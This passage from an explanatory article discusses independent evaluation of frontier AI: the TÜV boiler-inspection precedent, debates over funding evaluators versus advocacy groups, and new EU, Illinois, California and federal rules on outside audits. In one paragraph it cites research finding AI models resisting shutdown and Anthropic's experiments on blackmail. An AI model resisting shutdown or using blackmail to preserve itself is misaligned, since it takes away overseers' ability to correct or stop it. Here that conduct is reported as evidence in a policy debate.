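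Boiler inspection in Germany is another precedent. After an explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe how the association became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects everything from cars to medical devices. The owners acted without waiting for a law, but they had a strong reason to, whereas an AI company has less of one. An exploding boiler could destroy an owner's own factory, while an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe.

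One reader also worried that if an evaluator honestly tells a politician that today's models can't yet cause a catastrophe, the politician may relax just when he should be preparing. METR has repeatedly agreed that Anthropic's catastrophic risk is low, which could have this effect. But METR's November report on faster research made several forecasters more worried, and they took it seriously partly because its findings aren't always alarming.

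Alfour himself sees some use for test results. ControlAI cites work by Palisade, a research group that found models resisting shutdown, and Anthropic's experiments on blackmail. Another reader thought the money for METR and Apollo would have done more good at Palisade or a similar group. The choice is between testing to show the public that a danger exists and testing to measure how large it is.

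Alfour's case for moving the money has the same weakness he finds in evaluators. He explains why campaigning could prevent a catastrophe, but doesn't estimate how much a donation to ControlAI changes the chance of a ban. Founders Pledge split its grants between testing and politics, which makes sense for a funder who thinks each will achieve little without the other.

### What the law now requires

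New laws oblige some companies to accept outside scrutiny, but they do much less to make a company act on what the outsiders find.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice, which includes provisions on independent assessment, but the EU's AI Act applies to them either way. Founders Pledge expected the EU's AI Office to become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. The Office still relies on outside groups for some of its expertise, which is why FAR.AI and Apart received grants to develop manipulation tests for it. Defenders of independent evaluators had said they would help regulators enforce the law in this way.

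The yearly audit required by Illinois's SB 315 can catch a company that breaks the law's rules, but a company could follow all of them and still release a model with a danger that nobody had tested for.

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic had supported both bills since August and that OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them.

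Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed these verification organisations. Under its plan, a government would license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing could reduce this risk if the government were willing to revoke a careless evaluator's licence. It would do less to stop developers from choosing the most lenient licensed evaluator. Companies' power to choose their auditors corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

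Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a similar proposal in Congress in July 2026. Their FRONTIER Act includes a provision for independent verification organisations. OpenAI says it supports this provision and would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments to separate state rules.

For now, federal policy relies mostly on cooperation. According to Founders Pledge, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the government to evaluate frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge adds that the American and British institutes still operate on a voluntary basis. The September pledge at the White House is also voluntary, and NPR notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules.

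American developers therefore still make most of the decisions that determine how useful an outside evaluation is, including how long it lasts, what the evaluator may see and how much the public learns. They also decide what to do with the result. Neither the Illinois audit nor California's new framework and registry, as CNBC and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describe them, would force a company to hold back a model because an independent evaluator considered it too dangerous.
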